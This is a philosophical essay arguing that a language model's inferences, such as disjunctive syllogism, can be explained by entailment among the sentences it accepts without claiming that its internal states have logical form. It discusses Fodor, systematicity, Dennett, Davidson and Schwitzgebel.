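# Explaining inference in language models without attributing logical forms to their internal states

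## What inference and logical form mean for a language model

Inference is the step from premises to a conclusion that they supposedly support. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take such steps whenever they work out an answer from facts in a user's message. A model that accepts certain sentences will often accept what follows from them and reject what conflicts with them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to explain this. One proposal is that logical relations among the sentences a model accepts, rejects or produces can explain its conclusions, whatever its internal states look like. The language of thought hypothesis, by contrast, holds that thinking operates on internal representations with sentence-like structure, which suggests that an explanation of inference would eventually have to cite those representations.

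### From text to probabilities

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the usual design, the transformer. It maps each token (a word or piece of a word) to a vector (a list of numbers). At first the vector for "show" is the same in every sentence. Each layer then updates it through a mechanism called attention, which computes a weighted combination of information from other tokens and gives more weight to those that matter in the context. After several layers the vector may carry information about who is watching the show. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations, and a pattern of activations is an internal state.

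At the end, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To write a reply, the system chooses a probable token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pretraining adjusts them until the network predicts text well, on a corpus that often contains trillions of words, and posttraining adjusts them further using sample conversations and human rankings of replies. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of concluding that, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, a model does nothing except predict tokens. The training objective shaped the network but doesn't settle how the network arrives at its predictions, which is what the dispute about logical form is about.

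Suppose a language model receives the sentences "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book. Jane is not watching a show." If it concludes that John is reading a book, it has drawn an inference. This example, used throughout, is slightly reworded from *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (Wang and Shi, 2025). Wang and Shi generated thousands of such questions by filling logical patterns with names and everyday activities. They ask the model whether one can infer the conclusion from the statements, and they measure the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next token. The score is the correct answer's share of their total. In this example "Yes" is correct, so if "Yes" gets 0.6 and "No" gets 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

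So acceptance comes in degrees, and models differ. Wang and Shi tested ten open-weight models on questions with this pattern, some of which added "may" or "must". Four of the models assigned the right answer an average probability below 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they could score only on its written answers, got every sampled question with this pattern right. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

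### Entailment, incompatibility and logical form

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever they all are. Sentences are incompatible if they cannot all be true together, and a contradiction is the special case of a sentence and its negation. We can check both relations in the example by listing the possible cases. Let P be "Jane is watching a show" and Q be "John is reading a book". Either both are true, only P is, only Q is, or neither is. "P or Q" rules out the last case (the "or" here allows both), and "not P" rules out the two cases in which Jane is watching. Q is true in the one remaining case, so the premises entail Q and are incompatible with "not Q".

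The same count shows that "P or Q", "not P" and "not Q" are incompatible, although any two of them could be true together. In general, premises entail a conclusion exactly when they are incompatible with its negation.

Inference is an event, while entailment is a relation that holds between sentences whether or not anybody notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Form* similarly distinguishes two senses of the word "inference", which can mean a thinker's process or a set of propositions with an alleged consequence. Here it means only the process. A model can accept premises without inferring what they entail, and it can infer a conclusion that its premises don't entail. For instance, "P or Q" and Q do not together entail that P is false. If John is reading or Jane is watching, and Jane is watching, John may still be reading. Wang and Shi included this fallacy among their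 questions, with "No" as the correct answer.

The Jane and John argument shares its logical form with many others. An argument's logical form is the structure it gets from its logical words and the arrangement of its parts. The Stoics wrote such forms with ordinal numbers as placeholders: "Either the first or the second, but not the second; so the first." The Jane and John argument rules out the first alternative instead of the second, and logicians call both versions disjunctive syllogism.

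A sentence's grammar is an imperfect guide to its logical form. If a dog is a mutt and is yours, it follows that the dog is your mutt. But if a dog is a father and is yours, it doesn't follow that the dog is your father, even though the two arguments look much the same. The second is an old sophism, which the encyclopedia traces to Plato's *Euthydemus*. So finding a sentence's logical form takes some analysis, even when the sentence is in front of us. The encyclopedia leaves open whether thoughts have the same kind of structure as sentences.

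### Formal and material inference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, contemporary accounts treat logical consequence as both necessary and formal, though an inference can have one property without the other. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) reserve the term "logical inference" for inferences whose validity depends only on logical words such as "and", "or", "not", "if" and "must". In these inferences, true premises never lead to a false conclusion, however one understands the remaining words. If such an argument mentions Jane's show and John's book, it stays valid when anything else replaces them.

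Holliday and colleagues used this idea as an experimental control. For each set of ordinary questions, they wrote a matching set with invented words, such as whether a flugel was blimmed, so that knowledge of the world would not help. Across all their patterns, models' rates of answering "yes" to the two sets had a correlation of 0.85.

In "A is to the left of B, so B is to the right of A", the conclusion must be true if the premise is, so this is an entailment, but it depends on what "left" and "right" mean. Philosophers call it a material inference. Corfield (2020), in *Formal and Material Inference*, gives the parallel case of west and east and uses substitution to show that it depends on the meanings of those words. Replacing "west" with "larger" and "east" with "older" gives "C is larger than D, so D is older than C", which is invalid.

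Other material inferences fall short of strict entailment. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) is about a dialogue system in which a language model challenges a human expert's statements. Its stock example is the inference from rain to wet streets, which is reasonable until one learns that the street has a roof over it. Allen counts this as a good inference even though additional premises can defeat it.

Adding an unstated premise, such as "if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A", can turn any material inference into a formal one. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) argues that the material relations come first, and that words like "if" and "not" let speakers state relations they already respected in practice. This matters for explaining a model because an explanation that cites formal rules working on internal sentences needs either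 the additional premise, stored somewhere in the model, or a special rule for "left" and "right". An explanation that cites entailment needs neither, and covers left and right as easily as it covers Jane and John.

### Three claims about one answer

Suppose a model accepts the two premises about Jane and John and answers that John is reading a book. Someone might make any of three claims about this. The relational claim is that the sentences the model accepted as premises entail the sentence it produced. The explanatory claim is that the model reached its conclusion because the premises entail it. The structural claim is that some state of the model's internal activations has the form "P or Q".

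The structural claim is trivially true of the input, because any model that reads the first premise receives its tokens, including "or", in order. The open question is whether it is also true of the internal state the model later uses to draw the conclusion. For that state to have the form "P or Q", it would need distinguishable parts for P, Q and "or", and the processing would have to depend on how those parts combine. Millière and Buckner discuss a standard of this kind, the "bare inferential transition", which they take from the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Such a transition starts from representations with language-like constituents and applies a truth-preserving logical rule to them, regardless of their subject matter.

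A toy system shows that the relational claim does not establish the structural one. Suppose P is "Jane is watching a show" and Q is "John is reading a book". The system holds four numbers, one for each case: both P and Q, only P, only Q, neither. It begins at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The premise "P or Q" sets the last number to zero and rescales the rest, which gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). "Not P" then sets the first two to zero and rescales again, which gives (0, 0, 1, 0). When asked whether John is reading a book, the system adds up the cases where Q is true, gets 1, and answers yes. Its answers respect entailment perfectly, yet no part of its state stands for "or". The first premise could instead have been "It is not the case that Jane is not watching a show and John is not reading a book." This sentence has a different logical form, with two inner negations, an "and" and an outer negation, but it produces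 the same four numbers, so the state cannot have the form of one sentence rather than the other.

The four numbers are still about Jane and John, and they can be right or wrong. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says more generally that map-like representations in the brain lack the structure of sentences, but what they represent can be true or false and can be specified as a set of possible worlds. A state can therefore have the content that P or Q without having the form "P or Q".

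A defender of internal sentences could fairly reply that the toy system handles only two sentences. With twenty independent ones, it would need 2²⁰ numbers, just over a million. Something must also translate the English premises into operations on those numbers, and that translation depends partly on the word "or". Sentence-like structure may well be more efficient. This is a reason to expect such structure in a large network, but we would still have to find out whether a given network has it.

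In psychology, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) argue in *Reasoning about possibilities* that people mostly reason by building models of the possibilities that the premises allow, rather than by applying formal rules to sentences. An "or" premise produces one model for each alternative, and a later premise can rule some of them out. Whether or not the theory is right about people, it describes a reasoner that can reach the same conclusions as disjunctive syllogism without a formal rule for "or".

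With toddlers, the practical difficulty is telling reasoning by elimination apart from other processes that give the same answers. In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) showed two-year-olds a ball and an unfamiliar object and told them to point at the "dax". A child might reason that the dax is one or the other, that it is not the ball, and so that it is the new object. A child might also point at the new object just by matching the new word to it. They therefore tracked eye movements, predicting that a child who rules out the ball will tend to glance back at it before pointing, and concluded that toddlers do reason by elimination. Finer behavioural evidence can thus separate these processes, but a glance at the ball is evidence that the child rejected it and tells us little about whether the child has a mental representation of "or".

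The case closest to a language model is an old one about a chess program. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who heard a programmer complain of a rival's program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since one could count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program had that content. Cummins distinguishes between representing a rule and executing it. A program may bring the queen out early because its instructions lead it to, with no representation of the rule available to the program as a premise. In the same way a network might pass reliably from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q while nothing in it represents disjunctive syllogism. (Its premises could still be in sentence-like form, since executing a rule is compatible with either arrangement.)

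The relational claim also doesn't establish the explanatory one. Suppose a model always answers with whichever activity the second premise leaves out. It correctly answers that John is reading a book. If the second premise is changed to "Jane is watching a show", it gives the same answer, which no longer follows. The premises entailed the model's first answer, but the entailment had nothing to do with why the model gave it.

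### Leaving the structural claim open

The view at issue includes the relational and explanatory claims but leaves the structural claim open. Its output-level explanations cite relations among sentences the model accepts, rejects or produces, not the model's internal states. In the example, the explanation would be that the model accepts "P or Q" and "not P", that these entail Q, and that the model's answers track entailments of this sort.

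This is agnosticism about internal logical forms, which is easy to confuse with denial. To deny the structural claim is to assert that no internal state has the form "P or Q", and that assertion needs evidence about activations just as much as the opposite claim does. If researchers found separate parts for P, Q and "or" in a model, with later layers that depended on their arrangement, the person who denied the claim would be wrong. The agnostic would learn something from that finding, but would have nothing to retract, whether researchers found that structure or a grid of cases like the toy system's. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have found systematic computations in transformers and still debate whether these amount to a language of thought.

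If the explanatory claim can be true only when the structural claim is also true, nobody can consistently accept the first and stay agnostic about the second. So the evidence must first show whether the logical relation explains the model's answer or only describes it. Cummins had similar doubts about Dennett, who seemed to ascribe contents to a system without worrying about how they relate to what it explicitly represents. Cummins holds that when information a system does not represent explains its behaviour, the explanation always appeals to the rules the system executes.

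The evidence also has to settle whether we still need methods that look inside the model once we can explain its behaviour at the level of outputs. Chalmers calls the study of inputs and outputs behavioural interpretability and the study of internal mechanisms mechanistic interpretability. He finds a precedent for the contrast in the work of Donald Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s. Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and meanings from behaviour alone, whereas Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the person. For language models, the additional facts come from probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from activations, and from the analysis of circuits, which are the parts of a network causally responsible for its behaviour on a task. Millière and Buckner think we should look beyond behaviour to decide whether a model follows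 rules that hold regardless of content. Entailment might explain why a model said that John is reading a book, but we might still need to look inside the model to know whether the same process would handle a sentence about flugels.

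## The argument that inference requires internal logical forms

The best-known case for internal logical forms comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who revived the language of thought hypothesis in 1975. If the case succeeds, nobody can explain a reasoner's conclusion by entailment while staying agnostic about the reasoner's internal states. Fodor and later writers gave several arguments for internal logical forms, and these arguments differ in how much they prove.

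### Fodor's formality argument

Fodor began from the fact that thoughts tend to follow one another in ways that fit their meaning. Someone who correctly believes that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and then learns that Jane is not watching, will usually arrive at a true belief about John. This is puzzling because one brain state causes another through its physical properties, and being about John does not seem to be a physical property.

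According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor's solution drew on modern logic and Alan Turing's work on computation. Logicians can state rules of inference using only the shapes of symbols, and well-chosen rules lead from true sentences only to true sentences. Turing described a machine that manipulates symbols by mechanical rules. If thoughts are sentences in an inner code, a mechanism could look for one sentence made of X, "or" and Y and another made of "not" and X, and then produce Y. It would reach true conclusions from true premises while responding only to how the symbols are arranged.

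For this to work, the inner sentences need parts that the mechanism can act on. Fodor held that whenever a complex representation occurs in the mind, its constituents occur too. He also held that a belief can cause something only if the mind explicitly represents it ("No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation"). Dispositional accounts of belief reject this claim. Fodor exempted rules that a system never consults, so the chess program that brings its queen out early was not a counterexample to his view. He did not exempt premises, so if a belief that P or Q helps cause the conclusion, then on his view something in the mind has to represent it.

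This argument shows that inner sentences would be enough for a mechanism to respect meaning, but not that they are necessary. Like Fodor's mechanism, the toy system from the previous section ignores meaning, since its arithmetic does not depend on what its four numbers are about. Yet it never goes from true premises to a false conclusion. So a process can be formal, in the sense of ignoring meaning, without operating on logical forms.

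Defenders of inner sentences have a stronger argument when they ask what else could express logically complex thoughts. The negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. The toy system can express both negations and disjunctions, but the count of numbers it needs doubles with each additional sentence. So the harder problem is to explain how a reasoner handles an enormous range of thoughts.

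### Systematicity and the dilemma for neural networks

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this the systematicity of thought, and they found the same pattern in inference. Someone who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer R from "R and S". If thoughts are inner sentences, this is easy to explain, because a single operation detaches part of a conjunction whatever the parts are about. In 1988 they turned the point against neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument roughly as follows:

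1. Minds have representational states, which a theory of cognition should explain.
2. It is a psychological law that thought and inference are systematic.
3. An adequate theory must explain why this is a law. It isn't enough for the theory to permit systematic minds.
4. The only explanation is that minds use representations whose meanings depend on their parts and on how the parts are arranged.

This leaves anyone who models the mind as a neural network with a dilemma. If the network lacks such representations, it cannot explain why minds are systematic. If it has them, it merely implements a symbolic system, and that system explains the systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was that one can build a network that represents "John loves Mary" but cannot represent "Mary loves John" just as easily as one that can represent both. They did not claim that networks can't be systematic.

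Critics have disputed almost every step. Some think cognitive science can do without representational states, and others think Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic people are. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, for instance, argued that people depart from deductive norms more often than they would if they followed rigid mechanical rules. They also suggested that creatures are systematic because survival depends on tracking objects whose properties keep changing.

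The most important reply for language models is that a network can have structured representations without having symbols as literal parts. Paul Smolensky proposed giving a vector to each role in a sentence and to each thing that fills a role, multiplying each role by its filler, and adding the results. In a simplified version with one number for each person, John is 5, Mary is 3, the lover role is (1, 1), and the loved role is (1, −1). "John loves Mary" becomes 5 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, −1) = (8, 2). "Mary loves John" becomes 3 × (1, 1) + 5 × (1, −1) = (8, −2). Neither 5 nor 3 appears in (8, 2), but half the sum of its entries gives the lover, 5, and half their difference gives the loved, 3.

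Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such constituents are not actually present whenever the whole representation is, so they can't explain systematic inference the way symbols do. David Chalmers and others answered that networks can perform operations that depend on this hidden structure. The philosopher Murat Aydede thinks such a network might even count as having a language of thought. Anyone who wants to deny internal logical forms has to take this dispute into account, because failing to find a separate part for John in a model's activations would not show that the activations lack structure.

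In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that neural networks have yet to meet that challenge. Their main target is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a small transformer on many miniature languages. In each language, some nonsense words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. The network receives some examples and must interpret a new combination of words.

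Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 new combinations, varying which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51, always wrong on 25 and sometimes right on the other 24. On one combination, which differed only slightly from one it had mastered, its success depended on which colour it had seen least. It gave the intended answer 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. It could learn rules for repeating a disc two to eight times, the range used in training, but not once or nine times.

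These failures occurred in a small network trained for a single task, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Lake and Baroni did report in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 58% on their task, but models have improved a great deal since.

In their other argument, which doesn't depend on test scores, Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. One could build such a mind with a list of the four sentences, and it would behave perfectly. But analyzing the sentences into two terms and a relation explains why every one of these minds has all four sentences rather than only three, which the list doesn't explain.

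Their example also shows that systematic behaviour doesn't entail internal structure, and they accept that a list is probably the most efficient way to build such a small language. Systematic behaviour is still evidence of structure, and the evidence gets stronger as the number of combinations grows. A thousand names and a hundred verbs yield 100 million sentences like "John loves Mary", and nobody would expect a network to store them one by one. This favours reusable structure over a list, but that structure could consist of symbols, mixed vectors like (8, 2), or something else.

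The second step of the argument also may not apply to language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why we never meet a person who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Nobody has established a comparable law for language models. If some models turn out to be more systematic than others, their training could be a large part of the explanation.

### Bare inferential transitions

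Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, build logical form into their account of what inference is. They want to distinguish inferring one thing from another from merely being reminded of it. Their basic case is the bare inferential transition, which has to meet three conditions:

- Both the starting state and the resulting state are "discursive", meaning that there is a right way to divide them into meaningful parts. A sentence about a yellow banana divides into words, whereas one can cut up a picture of the banana anywhere and each piece will still depict something.
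- The system's architecture has a built-in rule that takes it from one state to the other because of how their parts are arranged.
- No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

In the example of Jane and John, a model would need one state with distinguishable parts for P, "or" and Q, and another with parts for "not" and P. The rule would be that "X or Y" and "not X" lead to Y, whatever X and Y are. The model must also have reached its conclusion in this way, and not, for instance, because its training data often mentioned John and books together. The toy system fails the condition about discursive states, so by this standard it never infers anything, even though its answers are always right.

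A rule is built into the architecture if, whenever the system has a representation that fits the rule's "if" part, it will produce one that fits the "then" part, other things being equal. The system doesn't have to represent the rule. It doesn't have to follow the rule most of the time either, because the claim is about what it would do if nothing interfered with its normal working. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum compare this to a person with aphasia who still knows English but can't produce a sentence. They count only things like brain damage or limited memory as interference, so a belief or desire cannot switch off a built-in rule.

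The rule can't be just another premise, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. Suppose a reasoner accepts "P or Q" and "not P" but needs a further premise to reach Q, namely "if P or Q, and not P, then Q". The reasoner now has three premises and still has to get from them to Q. If that step also requires a premise, the reasoner will need a fourth, then a fifth, and so on forever. At some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding a premise. So even the strongest defenders of internal logical forms don't expect to find every rule written down inside a reasoner, but they do require the premises to have the right structure.

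Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are stricter about inferences that depend on the meanings of ordinary words. When someone goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", they allow only two possibilities. Either the person also has the thought that red things are coloured and reaches the conclusion by a logical rule, or the transition is an association. They would not count a built-in routine that led straight from "red" to "coloured" as inference, because it isn't a logical rule. Nor would they count a model's direct transition from "A is to the left of B" to "B is to the right of A".

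They support their account with experiments on people. In one, by Reverberi and colleagues, people saw a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds, and then P for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made Q easier to process. But when the hidden item was Q, P became no easier to process, even though the sentence had mentioned both. A simple association between P and Q would not predict this difference. Still, the result shows only that people are sensitive to the direction of a conditional, and doesn't establish what format their thoughts take.

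Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that thoughts have constituent structure, and they offer the success of their account as a reason to accept this assumption. Someone who is agnostic about internal logical forms can therefore accept that bare inferential transitions are one way to infer and still ask whether they are the only way. If we reserve the word "inference" for these transitions, we will need another word for what a model is doing, and we will still need to explain why its conclusions follow from its premises.

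### Six properties of a language of thought

Researchers who want to look for a language of thought need to know what would count as one. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2023), describe six properties:

- Discrete constituents: the representation has separate parts, so one could delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact.
- Role-filler independence: a part stays the same whatever role it plays, and a role stays the same whatever fills it. John is the same constituent in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
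- Predicate-argument structure: the representation applies a predicate to something, as in "John smokes", and so can be true or false.
- Logical operators: there are symbols for words such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: the representations are available for inference, automatically and without help from natural language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or colour.

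They suspect that perhaps none of these properties is strictly necessary. They predict that the properties tend to occur together, and they find such clusters in human vision, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in people's rapid, intuitive judgements. They also cite a study by Piantadosi and colleagues, who taught people invented concepts such as "the tallest object that is either blue or green". Computer models with a full set of logical operators matched people's learning better than models that stored only features or examples.

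This makes having a language of thought a matter of degree, and a language model could have some of the properties without the others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues illustrate logical operators with an argument of the same form as the one about Jane and John. An operation that infers B from "A or B" and "not A" would work even if A and B were maps, because it depends only on "or" and "not". So a model could have states of the form "P or Q" without anything like an inner sentence for "Jane is watching a show". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also don't rule out that transformers will match symbolic models at learning such concepts.

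### Johnson-Laird's case against logical form

The argument for internal logical forms relies heavily on evidence about people, but Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Against logical form*, doubts that people reason with logical forms at all. He rejects the theory that a reasoner first recovers the logical form of the premises and then applies a rule that matches it. He doesn't deny that everyday statements have logical forms, but he thinks recovering them is extraordinarily difficult and probably unnecessary.

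One of his examples is another disjunctive syllogism: Pat is either in Rio or in Brazil, and she is not in Brazil, so she is in Rio. The conclusion follows by a formal rule, but people who know that Rio is in Brazil should balk at it. Adding "Rio is in Brazil" as a premise doesn't help, because the rule still applies even though the premises then contradict one another. In an experiment that Johnson-Laird reports, 100 Italian high school graduates had to choose between a conclusion of this kind and its negation, so guessing would have produced 50%. They chose the conclusion that follows by the formal rule 81% of the time when their background knowledge helped them, 75% when it was neutral and 54% when it hindered them.

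If disjunctive syllogism is a built-in rule, this result is hard to reconcile with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that beliefs can't interrupt such rules. They could reply that the conclusion does come to mind, but people then reject it because they know where Rio is. The experiment recorded only people's final choices, so it can't rule this out.

Johnson-Laird's argument about relations is harder to answer. Suppose that Philip is to the right of James, and James is to the right of Thomas. If they are sitting along one side of a table, Philip is to the right of Thomas, but at a small round table he may be opposite Thomas. At a slightly larger round table, the inference works for three people but fails for four. A reasoner who relied on stored premises about "to the right of" would need a different premise for each of an unlimited number of arrangements. Johnson-Laird thinks people instead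 imagine the arrangement and read the answer off it, which fits the theory of mental models described earlier.

Mental models contain some logical vocabulary, since they use a symbol for negation. Johnson-Laird also concedes that probably nobody can refute the formal approach as a whole, because its defenders can always change its rules. His evidence therefore doesn't rule out internal logical forms in people or language models, but it weakens the claim that inference requires them, because he describes another method in enough detail to run as a computer program.

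### Do language models only associate?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Their argument relies on a difference in how people change their associations and their inferences. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that poison was the cause. Two kinds of experience can undo such an association. In extinction, one item keeps appearing without the other, as when a bell rings repeatedly and no food arrives. In counterconditioning, the item acquires the opposite value, as when a shock collar makes a dog averse to leaving the yard. Inferences also respond to reasons. If you discovered that bananas were really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana.

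Their test is to look at what can change a transition between two thoughts. If extinction or counterconditioning can change it directly and reasons cannot, it is probably associative. They then consider four ways to change what a language model does:

- More pretraining. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will stop. They count this as extinction.
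- Fine-tuning with human ratings. If raters mark down replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing them. They count this as counterconditioning.
- Changing settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the system picks tokens. They compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which would disrupt inferences and associations alike.
- Chatting with the model.

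Chatting is the difficult case, because users give models reasons all the time and models respond to them. A model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples. Given that 1 leads to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7, it will work out that 4 leads to 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association. But they think that a thinker's reasons for drawing a conclusion must be things it believes, and that any beliefs a model has would be stored in its weights. Since the weights stay fixed during a conversation, they conclude that nothing a user says can become a model's belief, or its reason for drawing a conclusion.

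This is the weakest part of their argument. At the start of the paper they count momentary judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a momentary judgement could exist in a model's activations without any change to its weights. People can also reason from something they have just been told and forget it a minute later. In the example of Jane and John, both premises are in the user's message. If the message instead says that John is not reading a book, and the model concludes that Jane is watching a show, new information has changed its conclusion without any training.

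Without the evidence from chatting, the test also can't separate the two possibilities. If a network applied disjunctive syllogism to structured internal states, its developers would still have to change that rule by training, which Gottlieb and colleagues would classify as extinction or counterconditioning. The network would therefore count as associative even though it met all of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions. Classifying a network as associative also wouldn't rule out internal logical forms, since, as Gottlieb and colleagues note, an association can link two states with sentence-like structure.

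Other philosophers question whether association and inference are so different. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defends a continuum that runs from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Cameron Buckner, whose 2019 account Gottlieb and colleagues summarise, treats inference as a refined form of association. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, but he describes a group in the Selous Game Reserve that has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. When a lioness sees a new giraffe there, she judges that the situation is similar to earlier ones and attacks. Buckner counts this judgement of similarity as an inference, though it involves no formal rule. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the line between association and inference doesn't have to be sharp, so long as every direct way of changing a model is a form of conditioning.

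Buckner's account fits the lion example better than the Jane and John example. If a model solves the same problem about flugels, the new problem resembles the old one mainly in its logical words and their arrangement. A network that could detect that resemblance would be sensitive to the logical form of its input, whatever the format of its internal states.

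## Attributing beliefs and inferences without internal sentences

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require an inferring system to have internal states with a particular structure. Other philosophers think we can correctly say what a person, an animal or a machine believes and infers without knowing anything about its internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we don't know what is in his head. Philosophers who agree about Rudolfo still disagree about what makes the statement true and how much it depends on logic.

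### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its materials. From the design stance, we assume it works as its makers intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict it will act accordingly.

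Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs, and that there is no further question about whether it really has them. He wrote that Martians clever enough to reach Earth would certainly have beliefs, "no matter what their internal structure". *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay from the time of GPT-4, applies this remark to language models. It also notes that we could take the intentional stance towards a hammer but would learn nothing new about hammers.

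Dennett doubted that we store a sentence for everything we believe. You have presumably believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though you had probably never thought about it until now. On his view, the belief is part of a pattern in what you would say and do.

We base much of our prediction here on what the premises entail. If a model accepts the two premises about Jane and John, a rational agent in its position would conclude that John is reading, so we predict that the model will output that conclusion. The claim that the model infers this is true if such predictions keep succeeding when we change the names, the activities and the alternative that the second premise rules out.

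In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett answered the worry that this makes beliefs a useful fiction. He argued that a pattern really exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, even if the description has to allow for errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. Someone who already has the questions could record the model's answers in 1,000 bits, one per answer, or write down the rule "it says yes when the premises entail the conclusion" and list the exceptions. Picking out one question in a thousand takes about ten bits, so 50 exceptions would take about 500 bits, and the rule would nearly halve the record. With 100 exceptions, the list alone would take about 1,000 bits, so this simple method would save nothing.

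The questions need to include some whose right answer is yes and some whose right answer is no. If every question were a valid disjunctive syllogism, "it always says yes" would be an even shorter rule that fit the answers, and the data would give no reason to prefer the logical one. Dennett accepted that two descriptions could sometimes fit equally well, and he thought that no deeper fact would then settle which was correct.

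### Davidson on interpretation

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and when. But what the speaker accepts depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson argued that the interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. He thought this was more than a practical assumption, because a creature whose apparent beliefs weren't even roughly consistent would not have beliefs at all. On this view, an attribution is true if it belongs to the best interpretation of everything the speaker says and does.

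Davidson's interpreter needs logic even to identify a speaker's words for "or" and "not". Suppose a speaker accepts a sentence we translate as "P or Q", accepts "not P", and rejects Q. Before deciding that she is irrational, the interpreter should ask whether the word we translate as "or" means "or". If it means "if", her answers are consistent, because "P if Q" is true when P and Q are both false. The interpreter can test this by finding a case where she believes Q is true and P is false. She will accept the sentence in that case if her word means "or" and reject it if her word means "if".

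A language model learned "or" from human writing, so we would seldom have reason to translate its words differently. If it regularly accepted both premises about Jane and John but denied that John was reading, Davidson's principle would count against saying that it believed the premises. An occasional lapse would not matter much, and Davidson allowed that people can hold contradictory beliefs if they keep them apart. He also thought consistency was not enough, and argued in a 1990 essay on Turing's test that a machine's words would need suitable causal connections to the things they were about.

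He also thought that beliefs have effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* credits him with establishing the now dominant view that a person's reasons for acting also cause the action. This view commits him to internal causes but leaves open whether they have logical form.

### Schwitzgebel's dispositional profiles

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as someone with that belief typically would. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel 2022) includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer; to have certain experiences, such as surprise at finding none; and to think certain things, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. A person has the belief if their dispositions match this profile closely enough, and how close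 is enough depends partly on the context.

Schwitzgebel doesn't need to assume that a believer is rational overall, because each logical relation in a dispositional profile concerns a particular conclusion. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing P may involve a disposition to accept Q once someone shows that P implies Q.

Schwitzgebel argues that his dispositional account handles cases where neither "yes" nor "no" seems the right answer to whether someone believes something. Suppose a mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Schwitzgebel would say that she partly matches the profile of someone who believes he doesn't smoke, and that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about whether she believes it. We might say the same of a model that answers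 that John is reading a book but replies "nobody" when asked who is reading.

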